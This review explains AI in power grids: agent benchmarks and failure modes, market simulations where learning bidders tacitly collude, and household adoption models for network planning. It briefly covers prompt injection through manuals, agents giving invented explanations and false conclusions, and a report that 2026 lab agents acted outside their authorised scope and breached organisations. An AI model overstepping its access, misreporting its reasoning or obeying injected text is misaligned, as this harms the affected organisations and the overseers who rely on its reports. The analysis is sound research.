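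The full test had 13 scenarios on each of three networks. In four, the power flow solver initially failed to converge on a solution. Three had voltage problems, three had overloads, two had equipment outages, and one was the normal network, which can still break a strict limit. The baseline was the same kind of model making a single repair without running any simulation.

| | 14 buses | 30 buses | 57 buses | All |
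|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model with one action* | | | | |
| Fully repaired | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 3 of 39 |
| Fewer violations than at the start | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Power flow converged | 11 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Violations, before and after | 48 → 36 | 128 → 122 | 321 → 317 | 497 → 475 |
| *GridDebugAgent* | | | | |
| Fully repaired | 8 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 17 of 39 |
| Fewer violations than at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 27 |
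| Power flow converged | 13 | 13 | 9 | 35 |
| Violations, before and after | 48 → 8 | 128 → 67 | 321 → 162 | 497 → 237 |

*Counts of scenarios, converted from the published percentages.*

GridDebugAgent removed 52% of the violations, compared with 4% for the single action. Rojas and colleagues counted violations by rerunning the power flow on the altered network, rather than relying on the agent's own report. But the agent left more than half of the scenarios unrepaired, and on the 57-bus network it got the power flow to converge in only one more scenario than the single action did.

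As networks grew, full repairs became rarer and the average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5. Rojas and colleagues say that larger networks exceeded the agent's budget of 50 rounds. The starting conditions probably contributed too, since the 57-bus scenarios began with about 25 violations each and the 14-bus scenarios with fewer than four. The agent removed a similar share of violations on 57 buses (50%) and on 30 (48%).

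The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the repair loop, because the weaker system also had no tools and only one action. Many scenarios may have needed two changes. As with learned controllers, a comparison with an optimiser, or with a script that tries the same actions in order, would have been more informative.

### Scores against hidden answers

In 2026 researchers began to publish tests in which a program recalculates the physics and compares an agent's answer with one the agent can't see. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to identify the 20 pairs of failures that would cause the worst overloads in a 39-bus network. The network has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs, but the agent may run the exact calculation for only 80. A computer could easily run all 1,035 on a network this small, so the limit imitates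 larger studies, where checking every pair would take too long.

Agents could call two quick ranking tools to decide which pairs of lines to check. One ranks pairs by how heavily the lines are loaded before they fail. Mylonas and colleagues also wrote simple scripts that use these tools without a language model.

| Method | Worst pairs found and reported, out of 20 | Checks used, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
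| Script: rank by loading | 10.4 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 80 |
| Script: mixture of three rankings | 4.5 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 | 80 |
| Script: random choice | 1.6 | 80 |
| Command-R 35B | 0.4 | 19 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.3 | 28 |

*Averages over eight operating conditions for the models.*

GPT-5.5 would have found over four more pairs by checking the top 80 on the loading list, which it could have requested at any time. Its results also varied a lot between operating conditions. Qwen3.5 scored the same as a script that checks the top of the other, less useful list. Command-R found 2.6 of the worst pairs on average but submitted a final answer in only one of its eight runs, so most of its work received no credit. None of the models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for adjusting generation. A script that used the tool cut the average severity of the overloads by about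 8%.

Mylonas and colleagues present this as a pilot and not as a ranking of models. The calculation also ignores voltage and reactive power.

GPT-5.5 did far better on the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which has 41 kinds of small engineering problem, from fault currents to battery schedules. A solution scores 0 if it breaks a hard limit and 1 if it is the best possible. Each agent attempted one published case of every kind, and three also attempted a fresh case of every kind, which a program generated from a private starting number.

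| Model | Software around the model | Published cases | Fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (free version) | OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.93 / 0.85 | – |
| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.78 / 0.44 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode / Aider | 0.71 / 0.51 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenCode / Aider | 0.66 / 0.53 | – |

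*Mean scores. Each is from a single run.*

The models scored at least as high on fresh cases as on the published ones, so there is no sign that they had memorised answers. The surrounding software made a large difference. GLM-4.6's score fell by almost half when it was run in Aider, a program for editing code, instead of OpenCode. Many utilities can't send network data to an outside company and might have to run a smaller model themselves, so their results may be closer to the lower half of the table.

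The two results for GPT-5.5 are compatible because the tasks differ. Trashchenkov's problems give the agent everything it needs, fit on a page and mostly have a textbook method, whereas the search for bad pairs of failures requires a strategy for using a limited number of checks. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests analysis of grid equipment data, found a similar divide: leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. All of these tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later models may well score higher.

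### How these agents fail

An agent can draw a false conclusion from a solver's correct numbers. GridDebugAgent probably did so when it stated that the loss of line 2–3 caused high voltages. Elsewhere in their paper, Rojas and colleagues show a power flow of the 14-bus network with every line in service, and the same two buses have the same voltages, 1.07 and 1.09 per unit. If the repair example used that network, as the matching numbers suggest, the voltages were high before the outage. An engineer who believed the report might pay to reinforce a line that had nothing to do with the problem. In another exchange, the agent gave a line's loading as 67.2% and claimed that finding the line's exact power flow would require more data. A different agent reported the flow, about 323 megawatts, from the same kind of calculation.

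An agent's output can pass an automated check and still be inaccurate or unsafe. In a wind-forecasting test by Rojas and colleagues, the software accepted any 288 numbers between 0 and 1,500 kilowatts, the turbine's approximate maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the most detailed of three prompts, produced three-hour forecasts that passed this check but were wrong by an average of 1,102 kilowatts. GridDebugAgent's check is much stronger, but it covers only the network as it stands, and doesn't test whether the repaired network could withstand the loss of another line, as the N-1 criterion requires. It also counts a repair as successful whether the agent adjusted a generator or cut off customers.

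The check itself may contain an error. In one of Trashchenkov's problems, three agents correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the scoring program marked them all wrong. The program had misplaced one point on the path of the fault current, and the benchmark's reference solver did not reveal the mistake because it used the same code. Engineers who build a validator from the same software as the planner could miss an error in the same way.

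Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that a minor error in one agent's output can spread as other agents use it. One of the wrong answers in Trashchenkov's tests was a fault current a thousand times too small. Suppose the true current is 20,000 amperes and the first agent passes on 20. A second agent chooses a circuit breaker that can interrupt 1,000 amperes, and a third confirms that this is enough. Both are correct for the figure they received, but the breaker would fail when a real fault occurred. An error can also persist if an agent saves a false rule in memory after one study and applies it to every later one.

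An agent's decision is hard to trace when the only explanation comes from the model. If an engineer later asks why the agent recommended opening a switch, the model can write a plausible reason that had no part in the recommendation. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such after-the-fact accounts from testable evidence. A record of every tool call helps, but it doesn't capture what the model does between calls. GridDebugAgent gave a network's losses as 43.64 megawatts, apparently by subtracting total load from total generation in its own text. The answer was right, but no tool had computed it, which broke a rule set by the agent's designers.

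A language model receives both instructions and reference material as text, so an agent that looks up an equipment manual or an outage report may treat a sentence in it as an order. The sentence might be harmless in its original setting, such as a maintenance step that tells a technician to disable an alarm, or an attacker might have put it there. Rojas and colleagues cite several reviews that cover these injection risks. Restricting the agent's tools limits the damage, because an agent without access to switches can't open one even if a document tells it to.

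### Trials and use

Trashchenkov (June 2026) describes language-model agents in power engineering as almost entirely experimental. Projects announced by laboratories and companies fit that description. In July, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business to develop and evaluate AI tools for grid operators. The tests will take place in the laboratory's operations centre, which it described in an earlier release (2026) as a simulated control room.

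Language models are known to invent answers, according to a longer version of the announcement on AZoM. The partners hope to reduce this problem with "neuro-symbolic" tools, which combine a model's pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, argues that operators need automated help because data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. Language models are far too slow to react to such changes, but they could suit the other task he mentions, sorting large amounts of information so that a person can make the decision.

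Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) propose a similar role for the company's "Agentic AI based Co-Operator", which would use live readings and thousands of simulations to recommend actions for a person to assess and decide on. In Norway, the transmission operator Statnett has worked with the software company Graphwise on a chatbot that answers questions about grid data, according to Graphwise's *Alexander Anderson*, and planned a live demonstration for May 2026. A chatbot of this kind retrieves information but does not control the grid.

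Through the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, the Department of Energy wants AI to make grid decisions as much as 20 to 100 times faster. One of the first teams to receive funding, led by Arizona State University, plans an AI that would assess threats such as extreme weather and suggest solutions to operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026).

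Other Genesis work involves "foundation models" for the grid, which are large models that can serve many tasks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces a project to develop them. In the laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, one of the researchers explains that such models learn from voltages, power and frequency instead of text, and reports that they have shown the potential to speed up some analyses by as much as 1,000 times. A language-model agent could call one as a tool in place of a slower simulator, but would then depend on the model's accuracy.

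According to their sponsors, none of these projects lets a language model operate grid equipment without a person's approval. Unpublished trials elsewhere may allow it.

In 2026, AI laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported further cases involving Claude models. None of these cases appears to have involved a grid company or its equipment.

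## Agent-based models of electricity markets

Governments and grid operators sometimes change the rules of electricity markets, and a bad rule can cost consumers a lot of money before anyone corrects it. Researchers therefore test new rules in simulations. In an agent-based model, each simulated power company, battery owner or large consumer chooses its own bids, and the model calculates prices from all the bids.

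### What a cost-minimising model leaves out

The usual alternative to an agent-based model is an optimisation model that chooses the output of every power station to minimise total cost. Harder, Miskiw and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASSUME* that such models work well for studying a whole system but have limited ability to represent decisions that many firms make separately.

An optimisation model in effect puts every power station under one planner, who often knows next week's wind exactly, never bids out of habit and has no reason to raise the price. Real companies work from forecasts that may be wrong, and some keep a bidding rule for years because it has worked well enough. A company may also have market power, which is the ability to raise the market price by asking for more.

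Game theory can model market power by calculating a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids in which no company could gain by changing only its own bid. But *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) points out that computing the equilibria severely limits how complicated the simulated market can be. An agent-based model avoids this calculation by simulating one auction after another.

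### One simulated day

1. Each agent reads the information it is allowed to have, such as its own costs, a demand forecast and yesterday's prices, and submits a bid.
2. The market program accepts the cheapest bids until they cover demand. In the most common design, every accepted seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted bid. If the model includes the grid, the program also respects line limits, and prices can differ from place to place.
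3. The program calculates each agent's profit, which is its revenue minus its true costs.
4. Each agent uses the result to adjust its next bid, unless it follows a fixed rule.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts for one hour. Plants A, B and C can each produce 60 megawatts, at costs of €20, €40 and €80 per megawatt-hour. If all three bid their cost, the market takes 60 megawatts from A and 40 from B, and the price is €40 per megawatt-hour. Plant A makes a profit of 60 × (40 − 20) = €1,200. Plant B makes no profit, because the price equals its cost.

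If B bids €79 instead, it is still cheaper than C, so it still sells 40 megawatts and earns 40 × 39 = €1,560. Plant A's profit rises to 60 × 59 = €3,540, although its bid has not changed. Consumers pay €7,900 instead of €4,000. The same plants run as before, so production still costs €2,800, and a model that only minimises cost would not show the change.

### How a learning bidder finds the higher price

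Plant B does not need to know its rivals' costs to discover this. Suppose it can bid €40, €60, €79 or €90, and keeps an estimate of the profit from each bid, starting at zero. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it used:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (profit − old estimate)

On most days it uses the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tries one at random.

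| Day | B's bid (€) | Reason | Profit (€) | Estimate for 60 | Estimate for 79 | Estimate for 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Starting bid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | Random trial | 800 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | Best so far | 800 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 79 | Random trial | 1,560 | 600 | 780 | 0 |
| 5 | 79 | Best so far | 1,560 | 600 | 1,170 | 0 |
| 6 | 90 | Random trial | 0 | 600 | 1,170 | 0 |
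| 7 | 79 | Best so far | 1,560 | 600 | 1,365 | 0 |

When plant B bids €90, plant C undercuts it and takes its sales, so B goes back to bidding €79. Nobody programmed B to exploit the gap between its own cost and C's.

What B has learned holds only while the market stays the same. If a fourth plant opened with a capacity of 60 megawatts and a cost of €45, B would sell nothing by bidding €79, and its estimate for that bid would halve with every attempt. B's best whole-euro bid would then be €44, which would earn it €160. Recent simulations mostly use neural networks instead of a table of estimates, as learned voltage controllers do, but the agents still learn from profit.

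### Three open models

AMES, from Iowa State University, simulates an American wholesale power market. In Sun and Tesfatsion's *An Agent-Based Computational Laboratory for Wholesale Power Market Design*, traders compete on a small five-node grid, using learning rules drawn from experiments with human subjects. *ISO Net Surplus Collection and Allocation in Restructured Wholesale Power Markets* (Li and Tesfatsion, 2009) examines how the market operator's surplus changes when generators learn to withhold capacity and when demand responds to price. The operator collects this surplus when a full line keeps cheap power out of a town, because the price in the town is then higher than at the power station and the operator takes in more from buyers than it pays to sellers. As of May 2026, Tesfatsion's *Version Release History* lists a 2020 release as the current version of AMES.

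Harder and colleagues describe the agents in AMIRIS, a model from the German Aerospace Center, as mostly following fixed rules. This makes the results easier to trace but less useful for market designs the rules were not written for. Its developers have recently worked on batteries. Suppose the forecast price is €30 at noon and €90 in the evening. One battery can buy at noon, sell in the evening and earn the difference. If hundreds of batteries use the same forecast, they might push the noon price up to €65 and the evening price down to €60, so that they all lose money. Modellers call this the avalanche effect, and it is related to the price swings that automated thermostats can cause. In *Avoiding avalanches*, Schimeczek, Nitsch and colleagues (2026) studied how competing storage units can plan when their own trades change the prices they plan around.

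ASSUME lets researchers combine different types of plants, bidding rules and markets. It focuses mainly on the German market, according to its documentation. Its agents can learn with an algorithm related to MADDPG, which many voltage-control studies use, and simulations have included more than 150 learning agents. In one application, storage units with fixed bidding rules all lost money because of the avalanche effect, while learning units developed different strategies and made a profit.

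Another study with ASSUME simulated 24 German steel plants after they had switched to making steel with electricity and hydrogen. The plants offered to change their consumption when transmission lines were about to overload, and the grid operator accepted up to 88% of what they offered. The plants followed a fixed bidding rule. Harder and colleagues also caution that the results depend on the data users supply about the network, power stations and demand.

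### Market power or tacit collusion

Plant B's bid of €79 is its best bid as long as C bids its own cost, so it requires no cooperation. In tacit collusion, by contrast, several firms keep prices high together without agreeing to do so.

Suppose plants B and C both bid €150 and split the 40 megawatts that A can't supply. Plant B earns 20 × 110 = €2,200 and C earns 20 × 70 = €1,400, so both do better than when the price is €79. However, each could earn more that day by bidding €149 and taking all 40 megawatts. C would earn €2,760. If B responds by bidding €79 the next day, C earns nothing, and its two-day total is €40 less than if it had stayed at €150. Plant B is harder to deter. It would earn €4,360 by cutting its bid to €149, and C would then have to bid its cost for four days to leave B worse off than if it had stayed at €150.

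A price of €150 can therefore last if each plant responds to price cuts and gives enough weight to future profit. A regulator can't tell from the price alone whether this is happening, and would have to know how the firms react when one of them cuts its price.

### Bidders that punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for the same behaviour in electricity markets. They simulated four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts on a grid of seven buses. Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 megawatts, and the generators' costs were identical, moderately different or very different. They ran each combination with and without line limits, and trained the generators for 100,000 auctions in each of the 18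 resulting markets.

After an auction, a generator could see its own output and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. It chose only how steeply its bid would rise above its true cost. The price cap was €4,000 per megawatt-hour.

Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level without line limits. They were much higher with line limits, and rose further when demand was high or costs were similar. Some of this increase was bound to come from ordinary market power, because a full line can shield a generator from distant competitors. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore tested three markets with line limits more closely.

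In the main test, they forced one generator to submit the bid that would earn it the most immediate profit, given its rivals' latest bids. In both low-demand markets, the rivals lowered their own bids, the deviating generator's profit fell, and the rivals then drifted back to their earlier bids. One rival in one of these markets hardly reacted, probably because the other two could punish the deviation without it. In the third market, which had medium demand, no clear punishment followed and the deviating generator kept its gain.

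They then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The punishments disappeared, as expected if punishing a price cut requires memory of the cut and weight on later profit. But bids did not consistently fall, so a substantial part of the high price probably came from the line limits, even in the two markets where generators had punished price cuts.

In a final test, the generators took turns switching to their most profitable immediate bid. In the two low-demand markets, the first switches were profitable, but continued competition generally left the generators with less profit than before. The third market did not show this pattern. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that market power better explains those in the third.

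They call the results an alarm bell rather than conclusive proof, which seems right. They picked the three markets because these looked suspicious and suited the tests, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. Demand and costs stayed fixed during training, which makes a rival's behaviour much easier to learn than in a real market. The generators did not communicate when they bid, but the critics that guided their training could use joint market information. Real competitors would not normally train their software on each other's data.

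*Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024), a study of car charging, provides similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Two simulated charging hubs learned to set prices without sharing information. Their median profit was 0.45 on a scale from 0, where price equals cost, to 1, where the hubs act as a monopoly. However, two nearby businesses may well charge more than cost without coordinating, so a score above 0, which Plant B's bid of €79 would also get, is not by itself a sign of collusion.

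### How much depends on the algorithm

Learning programs can also keep prices high because they stop learning too early. Suppose C tried a bid of €149 at the start of training, when B was bidding €79. C sold nothing, so its estimate for €149 stayed at zero. If both plants later reach €150 and then stop experimenting, that estimate will never be updated, even though a bid of €149 would now earn C €2,760. The price stays at €150 even though neither plant would retaliate against a lower bid.

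*Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyzes this problem mathematically for Q-learning, a common method that works much like plant B's table. It gives conditions under which prices become fixed above the competitive level once experimentation ends, and a lower bound on the probability that this happens. Researchers call collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Consumers pay too much in both cases, but continued experimentation could accidentally break a spurious arrangement, whereas rewards and punishments can restore a genuine one.

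Training over 100,000 auctions would take 274 years in a market with one auction a day, and just under a year in a market with one every five minutes. A company would therefore probably train its software in a simulator first, against simulated rivals that may behave quite differently from the real ones. Computing time can also force researchers to simplify their models. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) modelled 60 British power companies, but only a chosen company or group learned to bid, and the rest bid their running costs.

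The form of the bids can also distort what agents learn. Suppose a neural network proposes a price of €4,200 and the program cuts it to a cap of €4,000. A proposal of €4,100 would lead to the same bid, so the profit doesn't show which proposal was better. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) shows that such corrections can make training appear to settle when the agents have not found good bids. Of the 12 earlier studies it lists, only one used bids that met all the requirements of real markets.

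Seredyński and Tsaousoglou defend their simplified bids by arguing that simplification makes collusion harder to find, so any collusion found with simplified bids would also be possible with more detailed ones. The argument is correct about what is possible, but agents might not learn to collude with more detailed bids, which also give them more ways to undercut each other.

Xu and colleagues criticise most of the field for treating a flat training curve as proof that the agents have reached an equilibrium. They suggest freezing every agent except one, training that agent to find its best response, and measuring how much its profit rises. In their simulation of a 39-bus network, the largest gain was 1.27% and the average was about 0.2%, so no agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone. This test is good at detecting unfinished learning, but it doesn't detect high prices. Plant B,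 for example, can gain almost nothing by moving from €79, even though that is nearly twice the competitive price.

Market rules also change the answer. A price cap of €100 would rule out the arrangement at €150. If each plant received its own bid instead of a common price, A could no longer bid €20 and profit from B's high bid, so A would have a reason to bid higher too. A result from one set of rules may not hold under another, and comparing rules is the main reason for building these models.

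### Shared bidding software in a real market

The best evidence from a real market concerns companies that use the same bidding software, which can raise prices in a different way from algorithms that learn independently. Owners of large batteries in Australia often use "autobidding" programs, which turn an owner's general goals into detailed bids. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, matched batteries to their software suppliers and studied their bids at five-minute intervals. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity for which he could identify the software supplier.

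For each battery, Eschenbaum took capacity offered above the market price, lowered the offer to the level at which it would sell, and recalculated the market. He also estimated the value of keeping the energy for later, since selling later may earn more. In the evening peak, the bids prevented sales that would have been profitable for the batteries' owners but would have reduced the profits of other companies whose batteries used the same software. The bids would make sense if they were set by giving those companies' profits nearly the same weight as the owner's.

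The test found this effect only when one supplier's software ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Above about 70%, one owner usually dominated, so there were too few cases to test. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different suppliers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

He puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year for the 2025 battery fleet. The estimate assumes all other bids would have stayed the same, and the cost could grow as companies build more batteries. The test infers the behaviour only from bids, so it doesn't show whether a supplier designed the software this way or the effect arose from the software's forecasts and calculations.

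In July 2025 the Australian market began publishing more information about how much energy batteries held. Batteries then responded better to shortages, which helps the grid, but the bids of batteries with the same supplier also became more alike. A regulator that counts only battery owners would have treated these batteries as independent competitors.

### RAND's simulation of AI adoption

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler simulation, developed at RAND, to study what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. Its operators are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which choose how much their customers consume. Each operator's payoff depends on its own cost or revenue and is reduced by a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply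 and demand.

At each step, the program picks one operator at random to change its power, unless a simulated communication failure has cut it off. The operator chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), so worse actions are less likely but always possible. If two options differ in payoff by 1, the operator picks the better one 73% of the time when T is 1 and 99% when T is 5.

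Tapia and colleagues represented AI as one of four advantages, and tested each separately:

- a choice from the operator's whole range of power levels, when operators without AI could choose only levels close to their current one
- more frequent turns
- half the risk of losing communication
- a higher T, and so fewer bad choices

They gave the advantage to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generators and the same number of aggregators. In other cases, they gave it to six operators of only one type. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps and tracked the total welfare of all operators.

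Problems arose only with the wider range of actions. With few adopters, welfare rose slowly towards its highest level and stayed there. With more adopters it rose faster, but more runs later fell to a poor equilibrium and did not recover. Tapia and colleagues think the size of the mistakes explains this. An operator with the full range occasionally makes a very large wrong move that the next operator may be unable to correct, whereas others can easily offset the mistakes of an operator limited to small moves.

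When AI-enabled operators were limited to small moves too, but kept their other advantages, the drift stopped. With this limit, however, welfare settled below the level of the best runs, about a fifth of the way down to the poor equilibrium.

The simulation provides little evidence about actual AI systems. It represents AI only as a different rule for choosing actions, with no learning or forecasting, and it has no power lines that could overload. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the 2020 model on which they based their own. In their version of it, before they added any AI, runs already fell to the same poor equilibrium. Every operator in that version could choose from its full range of actions, an ability they later gave only to AI-enabled operators. The result could therefore equally be described as a benefit of making some operators move in small steps.

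The paper is a working paper, and RAND notes that such papers may not have been peer reviewed. It also reports its results inconsistently. Tapia and colleagues say that progress was fast and stable with six adopters of each type, but they cite the graph for three, and elsewhere they list six among the levels at which runs became unstable. They recommend human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or confining it to less critical roles, but they simulated neither measure. They tested only a limit on how far an operator could move at once.

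## Agent-based models in network planning

A network company has to decide which transformers to replace years before the load that would justify the expense appears. Transformers and cables have traditionally lasted 25 to 40 years, according to *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025), a working paper on electric cars and distribution networks. A planner therefore needs to know which streets will get solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, in which years, and which transformers will overload as a result. Planning models simulate households that make a few large purchases over decades, unlike market models, which simulate firms that bid every day.

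### Why a regional average misleads

Suppose a town has 100 streets of 40 homes, and each street's transformer has 80 kilowatts of spare capacity on a winter evening. A regional forecast puts electric car ownership at 20% of homes, or an average of 8 cars per street. If all 8 charge at once at 7 kilowatts each, they draw 56 kilowatts, which is within the transformer's spare capacity.

But if each home independently has a 20% chance of owning an electric car, about nine of the 100 streets will have 12 or more cars by chance, and 12 chargers can draw 84 kilowatts. The differences are larger when neighbors copy each other. If half the streets have 16 cars each and the other half have none, the town's average is still 20%, but 50 transformers could each have to supply 112 kilowatts for charging.

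Rapson and Shaffer cite evidence that ownership of electric cars clusters geographically, at least in the early years. Ganal, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHomeID*, found a similarly uneven pattern when they simulated heat pumps in eastern Germany, with load growing only moderately at some local substations and strongly at others.

### From a household to a transformer

A typical planning model works like this:

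1. The modeller creates a list of households from census, building and survey data. Each has an income, a type of home, a heating system and perhaps a set of friends or neighbours.
2. In each simulated year, every household applies a decision rule to determine whether to buy.
3. The program updates what each household's neighbours own, which may affect next year's decisions.
4. It repeats this up to the planning date, usually many times with different random numbers.
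5. It gives each new device a daily pattern of consumption or production and adds up the patterns at each connection point.
6. A power flow then shows which lines and transformers would exceed their limits.

The decision rule in step 2 matters most, and modellers use at least three kinds. Suppose a household spends £1,000 a year on heating, and a heat pump would cut that by 40%. The pump costs £17,500, of which a grant pays £7,500.

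Under a payback rule, the household divides the £10,000 it has to pay by the £400 it saves each year. The result is 25 years, which is longer than the pump's assumed 20-year life, so the household doesn't buy it.

Under a threshold rule, the household buys when a score passes its personal limit. Xu and Qadrdan (2025), in *Agent-based modelling approach to explore efficacy of policies for heat pump uptake*, use

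score = 0.44 × economics + 0.27 × attitude + 0.29 × share of friends who have a heat pump

The economics term is the yearly cost of the present heating divided by the yearly cost with a heat pump. Spread over 20 years without interest, the £10,000 comes to £500 a year, so the term is 1,000/(500 + 600) = 0.91. If attitude is 0.5, the score is 0.535 when no friends have a heat pump and 0.61 when one friend in four does. A household with a limit of 0.6 therefore buys a heat pump once its first friend has one. *A Generative AI Technique for Synthesizing a Digital Twin* (2024) uses a similar rule for solar panels in Virginia, with separate terms for immediate neighbours and the wider community.

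For a survey-based rule, researchers ask people to choose between hypothetical offers and use their choices to estimate how much they value each feature, such as a lower bill or a subsidy. The simulated household picks the option with the highest total value, including a random term for everything the survey missed. With the random term on its standard scale, the household chooses a heat pump over a gas boiler 27% of the time even if the heat pump's estimated value is 1 unit lower.

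So the same household never buys, buys after a friend does, or buys about one time in four, depending on the rule.

### Two national forecasts

Xu and Qadrdan simulated 3,706 British households, each modelled on a respondent to a 2021 government survey. In the simulation, 30.8% of homes have a heat pump by 2050 with the £7,500 grant and constant electricity prices. The figure is 3.5% without a grant and 54% with a grant of £11,500. Making electricity 20% cheaper adds 12.2 percentage points.

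These results may help a ministry set a grant, but a planner can't use them to decide which street to reinforce. Each simulated household stands for about 7,600 real ones, and the program assigns each household's friends at random. The attitude score is also questionable. It comes from a regression that predicts whether people intend to replace their heating system, so someone who wants a new gas boiler counts as favourable to heat pumps.

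AgentHomeID, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IEE, is much closer to what a planner needs. For a regional study, it simulates every building in the area in five-year steps to 2045. Owners consider their options only when prompted by something such as a worn-out boiler or a change of owner. The program removes options that are illegal, unaffordable or unsuitable for the building. It also cancels some projects at random to represent obstacles such as a lack of available installers. Private owners decide by a rule based on survey data, while housing companies and public bodies calculate whether the investment pays.

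German law requires distribution companies to prepare regional scenarios, and several have used AgentHomeID for their planning. For the eastern planning region, its forecast differed from the national projections in both the total number of heat pumps and their locations. Ganal and colleagues attribute this to local buildings and owners' behaviour, which the national figures average out. That is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't show which forecast is right, and they can't be checked against actual installations until 2030, the first forecast year.

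### How often chargers run at the same time

Charging on the worst streets would reach 112 kilowatts only if all 16 cars charged at once. They rarely do, because drivers come home at different times and many don't need to charge every day. The spare 80 kilowatts can supply 11 chargers, so an overload would require at least 12 of the 16 cars to charge at the same time. The table shows how likely that is at a given moment if each car charges independently of the others.

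| Chance that each car is charging | Average draw (kW) | Chance of exceeding 80 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | About 3 in a million |
| 50% | 56 | 4% |
| 80% | 90 | 80% |

Measurements support the low figures for ordinary charging. *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders* (2024) used 42,089 smart-meter profiles that the Flemish network company Fluvius recorded in 2022. On a feeder with 40 connections, each car with a charger above 6.5 kilowatts added 2.0 kilowatts to the peak, so 16 would add about 32 kilowatts. Each heat pump added 1.2 kilowatts. The customers had asked for more detailed metering, so they may not be typical.

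Electricity demand is less predictable for small groups of cars or heat pumps than for large ones. Rapson and Shaffer compared the charging of 100 electric cars over five weekdays with the charging of groups of 10. The average load per car was fairly flat and similar from day to day for all 100, but it varied widely between the small groups and sometimes peaked sharply. This matters for local transformers, which in North America may serve only five or ten homes. Ganal and colleagues found the same contrast between 10 and 1,000 simulated heat pumps. Cold weather, however, makes heat pumps run at the same time across a whole region.

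Shared electricity prices can overload a street's transformer by prompting electric cars to charge at the same time. *Empirically Informed Multi-Agent Simulation of Distributed Energy Resource Adoption* (2025) simulated a real Danish feeder with 160 homes and a 400-kilowatt transformer, second by second, over 2024 and 2025. Without electric cars, the load never passed 227 kilowatts. With them, the first overload came at 03:00 on 20 April 2024, when all 36 cars started charging because electricity was cheap. It lasted one second, but overloads totalled 18 hours that year and 182 hours the next, as the number of cars rose to 86. Solar panels alone made almost no difference because the cars charged at night. When every car owner also had panels and a battery, overloads in 2025 fell by 39%.

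This result is a warning about a pricing scheme more than a forecast for the feeder. The number of cars followed a preset growth curve based on national registrations, and the program picked buyers at random, so neither income nor imitation of other buyers affected who bought a car. Every simulated car also responded perfectly to price. The paper does not compare the simulated load with the load the transformer actually carried in those two years, which would be the obvious test.

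### Why the past is a weak test

Suppose a street of 40 homes had 2 electric cars in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. One modeller assumes that each owner persuades one neighbour a year. Another assumes that people buy when the payback period is short enough, and that falling prices brought two more homes within reach in the second year and four more in the third. Both rules fit the data exactly, so those three years cannot be used to choose between them. If prices then stop falling, the imitation rule predicts 16 cars in the fourth year and the payback rule predicts 8. At 7 kilowatts per charger, the street would have 112 kilowatts of chargers under the first rule and 56 under the second.

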